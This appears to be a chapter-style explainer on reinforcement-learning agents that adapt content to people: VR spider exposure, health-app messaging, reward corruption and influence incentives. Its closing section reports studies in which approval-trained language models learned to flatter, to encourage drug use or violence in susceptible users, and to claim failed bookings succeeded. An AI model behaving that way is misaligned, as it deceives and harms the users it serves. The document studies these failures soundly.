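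They tested the method on simulated users based on a six-week trial with 41 sedentary adults. Fully pooling everyone's data worked very well when all users were alike and got worse as they diverged. Learning separately for each user could detect differences between people, but it was slow. Partial pooling had 26% lower regret (the reward lost by not always choosing the best action) than the best existing approach. *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (2020), an earlier paper on the same algorithm, describes the general trade-off, in which personalising can add variance and pooling can add bias. In the first row of the table above, the 2.00 is all variance, and the 1.00 comes from treating a new person as average.

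The phone study had five decision points a day, or about 210 per person. Even with that much data, Tomkins and colleagues let only the user's overall responsiveness and the effect of location vary between people, and shared the other weights. A spider agent with fourteen trials should personalise even less. It might start with a personal multiplier, so that everyone shares the same ranking of spiders but some people's readings rise twice as steeply as others'. The multiplier would also account for people whose skin conductance never gets near the top of the Alberta scale. Without it, their low readings would lead the agent to rate the spiders as milder for everyone else.

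Types are a sensible alternative if people do fall into separate groups. In one of the simulations by Tomkins and colleagues, the activity suggestion was the better choice in 75% of situations for half the users and in 25% for the rest. The algorithms were not told which half each user belonged to. Complete pooling barely distinguished the two halves, sending the suggestion 49% of the time to the first and 46% to the second. Partial pooling did better, at 59% and 36%, but was still well short of the ideal 75% and 25%. A designer who knows the types in advance could improve on this if a few trials are enough to identify a newcomer's type. With the Alberta data, eight types would leave fewer than three people in each, too few for a reliable average.

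### Three types of racing player

Barthet and colleagues had more than 100 recordings for their racetrack generator, enough to try dividing players into types. They grouped the players by their scores and by how their annotated arousal changed during the race, and found three types. Excited experts drove well and became steadily more aroused. Unexcited experts also drove well, but their arousal jumped at the start and then gradually fell. The third type, beginners, drove badly.

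Each type got its own nearest-neighbour model, which predicts changes in arousal from the most similar recorded moments. Each model compares three-second stretches of play on 29 features, such as the car's speed and its distance from opponents, and gives closer matches more weight.

The agent then designed tracks for three target arousal curves: one that keeps rising, one that keeps falling, and one that rises, falls and rises again. Accuracy is the share of moments when the predicted change is in the intended direction. In each cell, the first figure is for randomly built tracks and the second is for the agent's tracks.

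| Player type | Rising | Falling | Rising, falling, rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 58.0% → 78.8% | 76.9% → 96.2% | 72.3% → 87.5% |
| Excited experts | 50.7% → 75.9% | 89.2% → 98.1% | 56.9% → 75.3% |
| Unexcited experts | 89.8% → 97.4% | 35.8% → 53.4% | 63.5% → 72.7% |

The agent beat random construction in every case, but its highest scores were due in large part to the model. For unexcited experts, random tracks already scored 89.8% on the rising curve, so the agent's 97.4% was a gain of only 7.6 points. On the falling curve the agent scored only 53.4%, but this was a larger gain over random tracks.

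Oddly, the model also predicts rising arousal almost everywhere for the players whose arousal mostly drifted down, and falling arousal for those who grew steadily more excited. One possible cause is that the team discarded every moment at which arousal changed by less than a set threshold. A slow drift consists of small changes, so this step may have removed most of the unexcited experts' decline and kept the sharp rise at the start. Barthet and colleagues suggest other causes, including the artificial driver, which performs at about the level of a beginner and so can't reproduce how an expert would take the same corner.

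Only an artificial driver drove these tracks, and it accelerates constantly and ignores the other cars. The arousal model was trained on a single track layout. The percentages therefore measure how well the agent did according to that model, and Barthet and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether human players would agree.

### How an agent exploits a simulated person

A simulated person's predictions are wrong for some content, and an agent that searches for high rewards tends to find that content. Suppose a person's true average readings for the 486 spiders have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the simulated person's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. The spiders with a predicted reading of 7 will have a true average of about 6.1, because more of them are milder spiders whose predictions are too high than stronger spiders whose predictions are too low.

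Repeating trials does not reduce these errors, although it does reduce the chance that one spider looks best by luck. A simulated person without noise gives the same wrong response every time, so further training makes the agent more likely to act on the error.

The errors are likely to be worst for unusual content. A nearest-neighbour model predicts from the closest recorded moments, however different they are, so it still makes a prediction when the agent builds a track with four loops in a row and the recordings contain nothing like it. A spider system would have the same problem if its recordings included distant jumping spiders and close motionless ones but no spider that jumped at close range. A model that adds the effects of closeness and jumping might predict a 7 where the real person's reading would be 10. The agent would then appear to hit the target every time in simulation, but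 would frighten a real user much more than intended.

The designer can partly remedy this by keeping the agent close to content that appears in the recordings, and by fitting several simulated people to different parts of the data and distrusting any content on which their predictions disagree. The final score should at least come from a model that the agent did not train on. In the racetrack study, the same model was used to guide the design and score the result. Perhaps the safest use of a simulated person is as a starting point. The agent can use the simulated person's prediction as the group average in the shrinkage formula, then correct it with the real person's readings.

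### Replacing the brain with a predictor

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searches for images that evoke a chosen EEG pattern, using both a simulated brain and real people. Recording a person's response to every candidate image would be slow, so most of the work used the simulated brain, a neural network that predicts EEG from an image. The network was trained on data from ten people, each of whom had seen more than 16,000 images.

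The best of nine such networks produced signals that had an average correlation of 0.337 with the real ones. EEG is so noisy that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.388 by a cautious estimate, called the lower noise ceiling, so the network captured most of the predictable part of the signal. The correlation was higher at some moments, reaching around 0.6 about a tenth of a second after the image appeared. Such early responses mostly reflect edges and textures, so predicting them well is little evidence that the network can predict how an image makes someone feel.

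The predicted signals were also too clean. A program that identified from EEG which image a person had seen did better when its training and test signals were both predicted than when both were real. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage, but it means that an agent trained on predicted signals will face a harder task when it later works with people.

The search uses a second model, a Gaussian process, which fits the scores of the images tried so far after each round and estimates which changes would raise the score. An image generator then uses these estimates to draw new candidates. After ten rounds with predicted EEG, the similarity between the generated images and the hidden target image was 0.71, compared with 0.57 without guidance and 0.78 when the system could compare its images with the target directly.

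Ten people took part in the human tests. In the first test, they memorised a target image for a minute and then looked at other images for five seconds each, while their real EEG guided the search. They also rated how similar each image was to the target, and these ratings rose over ten steps. The scores computed from the EEG correlated with the ratings, but this analysis covers only six people. The researchers excluded the other four for poor recordings, without reporting a numerical threshold.

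The second test aimed to improve people's mood. After each image, participants rated how they felt from 0 (sad) to 1 (happy), and the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. These ratings served as the feedback, and EEG was not used. The result supports the search method, but it does not show that brain signals can be used to steer someone's feelings. The paper doesn't describe a comparison series of unguided images for either test, so some of the rise might have happened without guidance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't explicitly deal with differences between people.

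*EmoFeedback²* (2025) takes its reward for generated images from a vision-language model, a program that interprets pictures and text. This can work if viewers largely agree about what a picture conveys. But unless the model receives information about the individual viewer, it gives the same reward for a picture of a dog whether the viewer loves dogs or was once bitten by one.

### A memory for each user

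EROS, a system that edits photographs to make them feel more positive or negative, keeps a record of each viewer's reactions. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*, built its large library of possible edits from about 120,000 images that people had labelled with emotions. Each edit has a main concept, attributes, an action and a setting. The library serves as the group average, and the record of a viewer's reactions supplies that person's deviation from it.

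When a user accepts an edit, EROS stores it with the original picture and may reuse it on a similar picture later. When a user rejects an edit, EROS splits it into its parts and counts a rejection against each, so rejecting an edit with a skull in a dark wood counts against both the skull and the wood. This requires no retraining, and anyone can read the memory to see why EROS avoids skulls.

The memory does not allow for noise as shrinkage does. The chance that EROS will avoid a concept is the number of times the user has rejected it, divided by the user's rejections of all concepts. After a user's first rejection, EROS is therefore certain to avoid that concept next time, even if the user only disliked how the picture was drawn. Once a user has rejected twenty concepts once each, the chance for each falls to 5%. Shrinkage would instead give little weight to a single rejection until others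 confirmed it. A separate rule in EROS for strong dislikes bans a concept after more than three rejections in a row.

In a laboratory experiment with 35 people, 74.9% of EROS's first edits evoked the intended feeling, compared with 69.4% for a system built from large commercial models, which also kept a memory. EROS's total rose to 89.5% after a second attempt and 98.7% after a fifth. These totals rise with every extra attempt whether or not the system learns anything. The second attempt succeeded for only 58% of the pictures on which the first had failed, presumably because those pictures were harder. In a separate online experiment, a version of EROS that did not use its memory reached 77.8% on the first attempt and 97.3% by the fifth. Because the people and procedures were different, comparing the two experiments can't show exactly how much the memory helps, but the figures give no sign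 that it helps much.

Lin and Zhang also tested whether preferences last. The same 35 people chose between two edits of a picture, and later between the same two kinds of edit on a similar picture. Their choices matched 66.9% of the time, which Lin and Zhang compare with the 50% expected from random choices. But choices can also match because one edit is better. If each person picked the better edit 79% of the time, their earlier and later choices would match about 67% of the time without any personal preferences. A better baseline would be how often two different people make the same choice. If strangers agree 60% of the time and people agree with themselves 67% of the time, only the seven-point difference is due to personal preferences, and that is all a memory for each user could use.

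## Allowing for a person who changes during the session

A memory of someone's preferences is useful only while those preferences last. The spider agent also depends on the person's responses staying stable, though for a much shorter time, because it uses readings from the first minute to choose spiders for the fifth. By then the person may respond differently to the same spider.

| Process | What changes | How it shows in the readings |
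|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to similar, repeated content weakens | The same spider gets lower readings each time, while a very different one still gets a high reading |
| Sensitisation | A fright makes the person jumpier in general | Readings rise even for mild spiders |
| Fatigue | Attention and energy run down | Readings fall for every spider, including new ones |
| Anticipation | The person expects something to happen | Readings rise shortly before the spider changes |
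| Carry-over | The previous spider affects the response to this one | A spider gets one reading after a mild spider and another after a strong one |
| Lasting learning | The person comes to see the spider as harmless | Readings are still lower at the next session |

Anticipation could be a particular problem in the Alberta system because it takes its reading just before the spider changes, when a person who has noticed the rhythm would be most tense. Varying the trial length slightly would make the change harder to predict.

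A few extra trials can separate some of these processes. Suppose a person's response to a spider reads 5 at the start of a session and 3.5 near the end. The designer could show an unfamiliar spider that ought to produce a 5. If it does, the person has probably habituated to the first spider. If it also produces a 3.5, fatigue or a falling baseline is more likely. If the first spider produces a 5 again after two minutes of rest, the change was temporary. With noise of one point, though, a drop of 1.5 between two single readings is weak evidence, so the designer would need to repeat the trials or average over many people.

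Lasting learning is the hardest to establish. *Optimizing Exposure Therapy Protocols Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasiak, 2024) notes that extinguished fear can return, so a low fear reading at the end of a session is weak evidence that fear will still be low a month later.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues expect anxiety to fall over time when the content does not adapt. Habituation alone would therefore have lowered the readings while the target rose from 3 to 7, so the higher readings in the second half must have another cause. That cause could be the agent's skill, but any method that starts with the mildest spider will tend to show stronger ones later, and an early fright could also sensitise the person.

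The researchers also suspect that fatigue lowered the readings of participants who met the learning agent second. Their test found no significant effect of order, but each order had only 11 participants. A simple comparison of two groups that small reliably detects only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

### Why a constant target needs stronger content

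Suppose we can rate each spider's strength from 0 to 10, and the first spider a person sees in a session produces a reading equal to its strength. Each spider shown weakens all later responses by 5%. After *n* spiders, a spider of strength *s* produces a reading of *s* × 0.95ⁿ, so to keep the reading at 7 we need a spider of strength 7 / 0.95ⁿ.

| Spiders already shown | Strength needed for a 7 | Reading if the strength stays at 7 |
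|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 10.02 | 4.9 |

After seven showings, even the strongest spider produces a response just below the target of 7. The high phase of an Alberta session has seven spiders, so a person who had seen none before it would reach this limit as the phase ended. But the person has already seen seven spiders in the low phase. If those count equally, the target is out of reach from the start of the high phase, and by the end of the session the strongest spider produces only about a 5. Some participants in the study did reach 7, so they may have habituated more slowly, or the mild spiders may have counted for less. If a therapist caps the strength at 9, the limit comes after five showings.

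The agent cannot distinguish someone whose response has weakened during the session from someone who was never much afraid. In both cases it receives a low reading and makes the spider more frightening.

Changing the kind of content can postpone the limit. If the person habituates separately to two very different spiders of equal strength, alternating between them allows fourteen showings instead of seven. Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, also uses variety. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the app records each message it delivers, so that a user is highly unlikely to receive the same one twice. With spiders, variety helps only as far as the person finds them different, so someone who has got used to spiders in general will not be much more afraid of a red one.

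### When the therapist wants fear to fall

In exposure therapy, a weakening response may be the aim, but the Alberta reward penalizes it. Suppose one spider first produces a response of 7, which then weakens by 5% at each showing. Over seven showings, its reward falls from 1 to 0.79 and averages 0.92. A second spider produces a 7 every time and always earns 1. The agent will learn to favor the second spider, even though the patient isn't getting used to it.

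Fourteen noisy trials are too few for the agent to learn this preference reliably. An agent that pooled data from hundreds of patients could learn it, and might then favour the content people recover from most slowly. This would matter less if Craske is right that a fall in fear within the session predicts the outcome poorly, but nobody would choose slow recovery as a goal. A therapist could avoid the problem by lowering the target as treatment goes on, or by keeping the spider the same and rewarding the fall in fear.

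Tomasiak's simulations, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, take the second approach further. A reinforcement-learning agent plays the therapist and plans a series of exposures for a simulated patient, with the goal of extinguishing as much fear as possible. The simplest patient follows the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard account of how animals learn to associate events. After each exposure,

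new expectation = old expectation + *α* × (what happened − old expectation)

where 1 stands for harm, 0 for no harm, and *α* is the patient's learning rate. A patient who is certain of harm starts at 1. With an *α* of 1/3, the expectation drops to 0.67 after one harmless exposure, 0.44 after two and 0.02 after ten. A slower patient with an *α* of 0.1 is still at 0.35 after ten. In this model, surprise drives all the learning, as in Craske's account.

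Tomasiak drew the learning rates from a distribution averaging 1/3 and tried sessions of different lengths, including 24, 32 and 64 exposures. The number of exposures and the reward formula both strongly affected whether the agent found an efficient schedule. With one of the reward formulas, agents trained on the software's default settings did not all learn the same schedule, but agents trained on tuned settings did. Settings chosen for the simplest patient gave comparable results with two more complex ones.

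The simplest simulated patient has a serious flaw, which Tomasiak acknowledges. Harmless exposures erase its fear, so the fear cannot return after a break, and an agent trained on it has no incentive to prevent relapse. In the most complex of the three models, the patient can attribute the original scare and the later harmless exposures to different hidden causes, so the old fear survives and can return. This is closer to what happens in people. The thesis makes a good case for rewarding the outcome of treatment, but its schedules have not yet been tested on real patients.

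### Blaming the colour for habituation

A change in the person can also make the agent misjudge the effect of the content. Suppose the agent shows a spider of strength 7 eight times, first grey four times and then red four times. The colour makes no difference to this person, whose response weakens by 5% with each showing. The grey readings average 6.5 and the red ones 5.3, so the agent estimates that red lowers fear by 1.2 points. Later, when the person is too frightened, the agent turns the spider red, which does not reduce the fear.

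More trials in the same order would not correct the mistake. Even if red added half a point of fear, it would still appear calming. The Alberta agent could make the same error because it credits each reward to its latest action, and a drop in the reading may happen to follow a change of colour.

The order of the trials makes a large difference:

| Order (G = grey, R = red) | Apparent effect of red |
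|---|---|
| G G G G R R R R | −1.2 |
| G R G R G R G R | −0.3 |
| G R R G R G G R | 0.0 |

Simple alternation leaves some error because red always comes one step later than grey. The third order balances the early and late positions, so the steady decline cancels out. A random order with four showings of each colour is right on average, but in a single session it is typically off by about half a point. However, it also protects against unforeseen changes if the designer has enough sessions to average.

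Adding the number of earlier spiders to the response model works poorly if the agent has shown all the grey spiders first, because colour and time then change almost together. When the noise is one point, the estimated effect of colour has a standard error of 1.4 points in the first order and 0.7 points in the third.

Alberta sessions are closer to the first order, so habituation hides part of each attribute's effect, while sensitisation exaggerates it. A balanced order would require the agent to keep returning to milder spiders and would use eight of the fourteen trials on one attribute. It would also make the session less gradual, which a therapist may not want.

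### Rest, reference spiders and recent readings

Rest is the most direct remedy for habituation and fatigue. In the example with the limit of 10, the response after seven showings has fallen to 70% of its original strength. If a minute's rest restores half of the loss, the response recovers to 85%, and the agent can hold the reading at 7 for four more spiders. The patient then spends 60 seconds resting for every 80 seconds of useful exposure. Rest may also undo the decline the therapist hoped for, and the end of a rest can become a cue that something frightening is coming.

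Showing the same reference spider at intervals lets the agent track the decline. If the reference spider produced a 5 at first and now produces a 4, the agent can scale its other predictions down by 20%. But the readings are noisy. If each showing lowers the response by 5%, four showings should lower the reference reading by 0.9 points, which is less than the typical difference between two readings of an unchanged person. The person also sees the reference spider most often. If habituation is specific to each spider, the person will habituate to the reference more than to the others, and the agent will overcorrect.

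The agent can also give recent readings more weight, for example by keeping a running estimate and moving it part of the way towards each new reading. Moving it halfway each time keeps the estimate about one trial behind a steady decline, but leaves it as noisy as an average of three readings. Moving it a tenth of the way reduces the noise to that of an average of 19 readings, but the estimate eventually trails by nine trials, most of a session. This method also needs repeated readings of the same thing, which the Alberta agent's table rarely gets. The agent would do better to keep one running estimate of how responsive the person is overall.

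### How health apps count past messages

Designers of health apps have dealt with similar problems for years. A phone message that suggests a walk may help now but make the user more likely to ignore the next one. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) explains that HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, cannot explore freely because too many suggestions burden users, habituate them and make them disengage.

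*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the first HeartSteps study, the app's suggestions had less effect on walking the longer people had been in the study. Five times a day for 42 days, the app had a fixed 30% probability of sending a suggestion to each of 37 adults. Because the app sent suggestions at random, the decline cannot have come from an algorithm that picked worse moments later on. The effect also appeared smaller when a user had recently received many suggestions.

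For the next version, the team therefore gave the agent a dosage variable, a running count of recent messages:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision

A user who gets a suggestion at every decision time approaches a dosage of 20. If the messages stop, the dosage halves in a little under three days. The dosage also includes reminders to stop sitting, since they also burden the user.

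The agent estimates how much a suggestion would increase walking in the next half hour and how much it would reduce later rewards by raising the dosage. Suppose the immediate gain is 0.10. If the future loss is 0.04 at a low dosage and 0.12 at a high one, sending the suggestion is worthwhile only at the low dosage. To keep the second estimate simple, Liao and colleagues assume that a suggestion affects the future only through the dosage, and not, for example, by changing where the user will be tomorrow. This is surely not quite true, but it leaves the agent far less to learn from noisy data.

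When a user is available, the agent sends a suggestion with a probability between 10% and 80%, so its choice is always partly random. This randomness keeps the agent learning if the user changes, and it lets researchers estimate the effects of messages afterwards. It also means that some users will receive suggestions that the agent predicts will do more harm than good.

*Did we personalize?* (2023) describes a later, larger HeartSteps trial, which had 91 users and used the same dosage formula. Data on how people tire of messages are still scarce, however. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) builds simulated users by training a model on data from about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers, then refining it with HeartSteps data. The 1,500 people received no suggestions, so the model can learn from their records how people normally move, but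 not how they respond to repeated messages. It has to learn that from the HeartSteps studies, which were much smaller and differed in their users, technology and messages.

Oralytics puts the burden into the reward. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the agent's reward as brushing quality minus a cost. Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The cost applies only when the app sends a message, and it depends on roughly the past week:

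- 100 if the user received messages at more than about 80% of recent decision times
- another 100 if the user received messages at more than about 50% of them and has been brushing well, with an average above 111 seconds

If a user averages 120 seconds and has received messages 60% of the time, a message that would raise the next session from 115 seconds to 120 earns the agent a reward of only 20, compared with 115 for sending nothing. If a user averages 80 seconds and has received messages just as often, the agent can send another without a penalty.

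The researchers considered full reinforcement learning, which would learn the delayed effects from data, but they did not expect 140 decision times per user to be enough with such noisy brushing data. The spider agent has a tenth as many trials. The cost term builds the delayed effect into the reward in advance, so the agent can use a simpler method that uses only the immediate reward.

Trella and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations with 72 users. When a simulated user had received too many messages, further messages had less effect for a week. Depending on the version of the simulation, the effect fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its usual size. It recovered if the agent then held back. The researchers judged each agent by the users' brushing alone, leaving out the penalty. In all three versions, the agent with no penalty did worst, both for the average user and for users near the bottom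 in brushing.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because the reward's penalty began at exactly the thresholds where the simulated users lost interest. The simulations used brushing data from 13 people who had received no messages, so they could not show where the real thresholds are. The test does show that a simple penalty can replace long-term planning if people tire in roughly this way. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the version used in a trial with patients, which still aimed to send prompts only when they were likely to work.

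A spider system could use the dosage variable more easily than the penalty. Each spider would add to the dosage in proportion to its strength, and the response model would predict weaker responses at higher dosages. The agent should start from the average habituation rate of earlier people. A penalty on strong spiders makes sense only if the agent has an alternative, such as a rest or a milder spider that the therapist would also accept. Otherwise, the penalty implicitly lowers the target.

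### Ratings that depend on what came before

When the feedback is a person's judgement of the agent, it can change even if the person's response to the content does not. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people who train an agent judge its behaviour relative to its recent behaviour. The same action gets less praise, or even criticism, if the trainer has watched the agent get worse rather than improve.

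Feedback that depends on the system's current behaviour can be modelled as an advantage, meaning the value of an action minus the value of the system's usual behaviour. Suppose a system generates calming images, and one image is worth 6 to the person using it. If the system's usual images are worth 4, the person rates this one +2. Once the system has learned to generate images worth 6 every time, the person rates the same image 0.

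An agent that uses the ratings as ordinary rewards will treat its best image as no longer working and try others. Its usual standard will then fall, and the original image will seem good again by comparison. The ratings would look much like habituation followed by recovery, but the person likes the image as much as ever, so a rest would not help. MacGlashan and colleagues propose an algorithm that instead uses each rating as a signal to do more or less of the action, so a rating of 0 leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged.

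Distress ratings might involve a judgement of the agent, whereas skin conductance doesn't. After several terrifying spiders, a person may be relieved by a moderate one and rate it 4, but rate the same spider 6 after several dull ones. Asking "How anxious are you now?" rather than "Is this one better?" can reduce this effect because it prompts less comparison with the last spider. A fixed reference spider also gives people a standard that doesn't change with the agent's choices.

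## Preventing misleading readings and unwanted influence

Noise, habituation and shifting standards distort the readings whatever the agent does. Other errors arise because the agent learns from a reward it can earn by moving the reading towards the target, whether or not the person feels the intended fear.

The agent can produce the target reading without the target state, for example by startling someone who is not especially afraid. It can also change the person so that the target becomes easier to reach, for example by making them so jumpy that ordinary spiders produce a fear level of 7. The person can influence the agent too, by looking away, controlling their breathing or giving false ratings.

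### Signs in the logs

| Failure | Example | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the reading | A jumping spider startles someone who isn't afraid of it | Skin conductance peaks within seconds of each jump and then fades, while the distress rating stays at 30 |
| Changing the person | An early scare leaves the person jumpy | A reference spider that produced a 3 before the scare produces a 5 for the rest of the session |
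| Steering by the person | The person looks at the floor | The reading drops in the middle of a trial, just after the headset turns away from the spider |

The Alberta equipment could reveal most of these patterns, because the skin sensor runs continuously and the program saves the distress rating every second. The agent receives only one reading every 20 seconds, which is too infrequent to show them. Movement can disturb the sensor, so Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues told participants to keep still. If a spider makes someone flinch, the flinch alone may raise the reading.

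None of these signs is proof, because an accidental fright may raise the readings for a reference spider even if the agent has learned nothing from it. If early scares become more common as the agent gains experience over many sessions, it has probably learned to use them.

Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues expect that people with arachnophobia may avoid looking at the spider. Suppose a spider would produce a reading of 7 in someone who watched it, but the person looks at the floor and the reading is 4. An agent seeking a higher reading would treat the spider as too mild and make it more frightening, so the person's next glance would be worse. Slow breathing would have the same effect if it lowered the reading, and a breathing sensor would show longer breaths just before the drop.

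A person who wants a milder spider has a reason to exaggerate their distress. In the Alberta system, a false distress rating wouldn't help them because ratings don't enter the reward, but fidgeting might get them a milder spider. If ratings did count, it would be suspicious for a rating to jump to 100 as each new spider appears, before the skin has had time to respond, and fall as soon as the spider gets milder. Letting the person openly ask for a pause or a milder spider can remove much of the motive to exaggerate. When the person wasn't looking at the spider, the agent should treat the reading as missing, not low.

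### Why averaging does not remove a startle

Suppose the target fear is 7, and a motionless spider produces a fear of 7 and readings that average 7. A jumping spider produces a fear of only 4, but the startle adds 3 points to each reading, so its readings also average 7. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, showing each spider 16 times reduces the standard error of its average reading to 0.25. The repeated showings strengthen the agent's evidence that the jumping spider is on target, although the fear it produces is still 3 points too low.

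Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, call this kind of error reward corruption. They write the observed reward as *Cₛ*(*r*), where *r* is the true reward and the corruption function *Cₛ* can differ from one state *s* to another. For the motionless spider, *Cₛ* leaves the reward unchanged. For the jumping spider, it turns the true reward of 0.47 for a fear of 4 into an observed reward of 1. Unlike random noise, corruption makes the average reward wrong, and the agent can seek out states where corruption raises its observed reward. In one of their examples, an agent in a boat-racing game earned a high score by circling and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

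Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can solve this problem without some assumption about the corruption. For every world that produces a given set of observed rewards, they construct a mirror world with the same observations but the opposite true rewards, so that a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1. Because the agent behaves identically in both worlds, it loses in one whatever it gains in the other. Any agent's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. An agent that knows some rewards may be corrupt can still fail badly if it cannot tell which ones.

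The solution is to judge a state from a different situation. The agent normally learns about the jumping spider only while the spider is jumping, when the startle affects the reading. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from a situation known to be reliable, or from more than 2*q* situations when at most *q* are unreliable. If at most one situation is unreliable, three are enough, because the majority must be right.

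For the spider system, the designer could compare the reading during the trial with a rating of the spider's picture in the calm landscape and another the next day. The startle affects only the reading. But the theorem assumes observations without noise, and a patient who is embarrassed by the fear may play it down in both ratings.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest choosing at random among the options that look good, which helps when genuine successes far outnumber corrupt ones. If 40 spiders have readings near 7 and four of them do so because they startle the person, a random choice picks a startling one 10% of the time. An agent that always picks the spider with the reading closest to the target could settle on a startling one and show it for the rest of the session.

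### When changing the person pays

An agent may also earn more reward by changing the person than by finding better content. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by improving its model of its readers or by making the readers more predictable. The incentive to make readers more predictable is hidden if the recommender behaves as though the incentive didn't exist, and a small change to the training can lead it to act on that incentive.

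*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with reward functions that depend on the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first one earns −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one earns +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so from the third step on the system earns more by converting Bob than by leaving him alone, although he would have objected at the start.

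The same thing can happen with a fixed target. Suppose a person's reading never goes above 5 with ordinary spiders. A spider that leaps at their face produces a 10, and afterwards they are so jumpy that ordinary spiders produce a 7. With the Alberta reward and a target of 7, a 5 earns 0.75, a 10 earns 0.47 and a 7 earns 1.

| Trials in the plan | Total reward, ordinary spiders only | Total reward, leap first |
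|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.47 |
| 7 | 5.25 | 6.47 |

An agent has a reason to use the leap if it plans three or more trials ahead, but not if it plans only one or two. If it plans indefinitely and discounts later rewards, it has a reason to use the leap once the discount factor *γ* is above about 0.53. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if influence is permanent and the average reward after it is higher than any available without it, a long enough planning horizon always makes influence the best choice.

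### Do short horizons help?

A one-trial horizon removes the incentive for the leap in this example, and it loses little if the designer has built habituation into the response model. It doesn't stop the agent from gaming the reading, because a startle earns reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait, which increases clicks now and erodes trust later. A recommender that optimizes only one step ahead will choose clickbait because the later loss of trust doesn't count against it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it.

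It can also be surprisingly difficult to make an agent short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which the agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its previous choice as well as the current one:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point, so an agent that maximizes only the immediate reward should defect. Yet in three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

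This happened because the agent credited its current choice with the effect of its previous one. It usually repeated its last choice, so cooperation mostly earned 0 and defection mostly earned −0.5. Because its table did not record the previous choice, cooperation looked at least as good as defection. The Alberta table does not record earlier spiders either, so if the agent often shows the same few spiders after a scare, it may credit them with the effect of the scare.

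The designer can also lengthen an agent's planning horizon by accident. Krueger and colleagues trained groups of short-sighted learners and periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. The survivors had often given up immediate reward for later reward. Someone who builds ten versions of a spider agent and keeps the one with the best whole-session scores is selecting in the same way, even if each version plans only one trial ahead.

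As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's actions went to the next learner. This mostly worked in the simple tests, but not in a simulated news recommender.

### Language models trained on users' approval

The clearest experiments on this kind of influence involve chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models to reward Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to behave safely. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice on risky behaviour and politics, with 128,000 opening situations in all.

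Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted encouragement. It also learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error.

In those runs, every user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and added hints of gullibility or dependence to those users' background descriptions. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and to behave properly with the other 98%. The exact hint didn't matter much, and the model also targeted susceptible users when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

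Two remedies gave limited protection. Mixing in safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before training often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

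No real people took part, and the researchers designed the situations so that harmful replies would be rewarded. The results show that this training can find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real users would reward such replies.

OpenAI provided evidence from real use the following year. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial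 seemed to like it.

The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things, so the case can't isolate the effect of the ratings. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to regret. But Bob's later approval would also count as long-term satisfaction, so the change could strengthen an incentive to alter what satisfies people.

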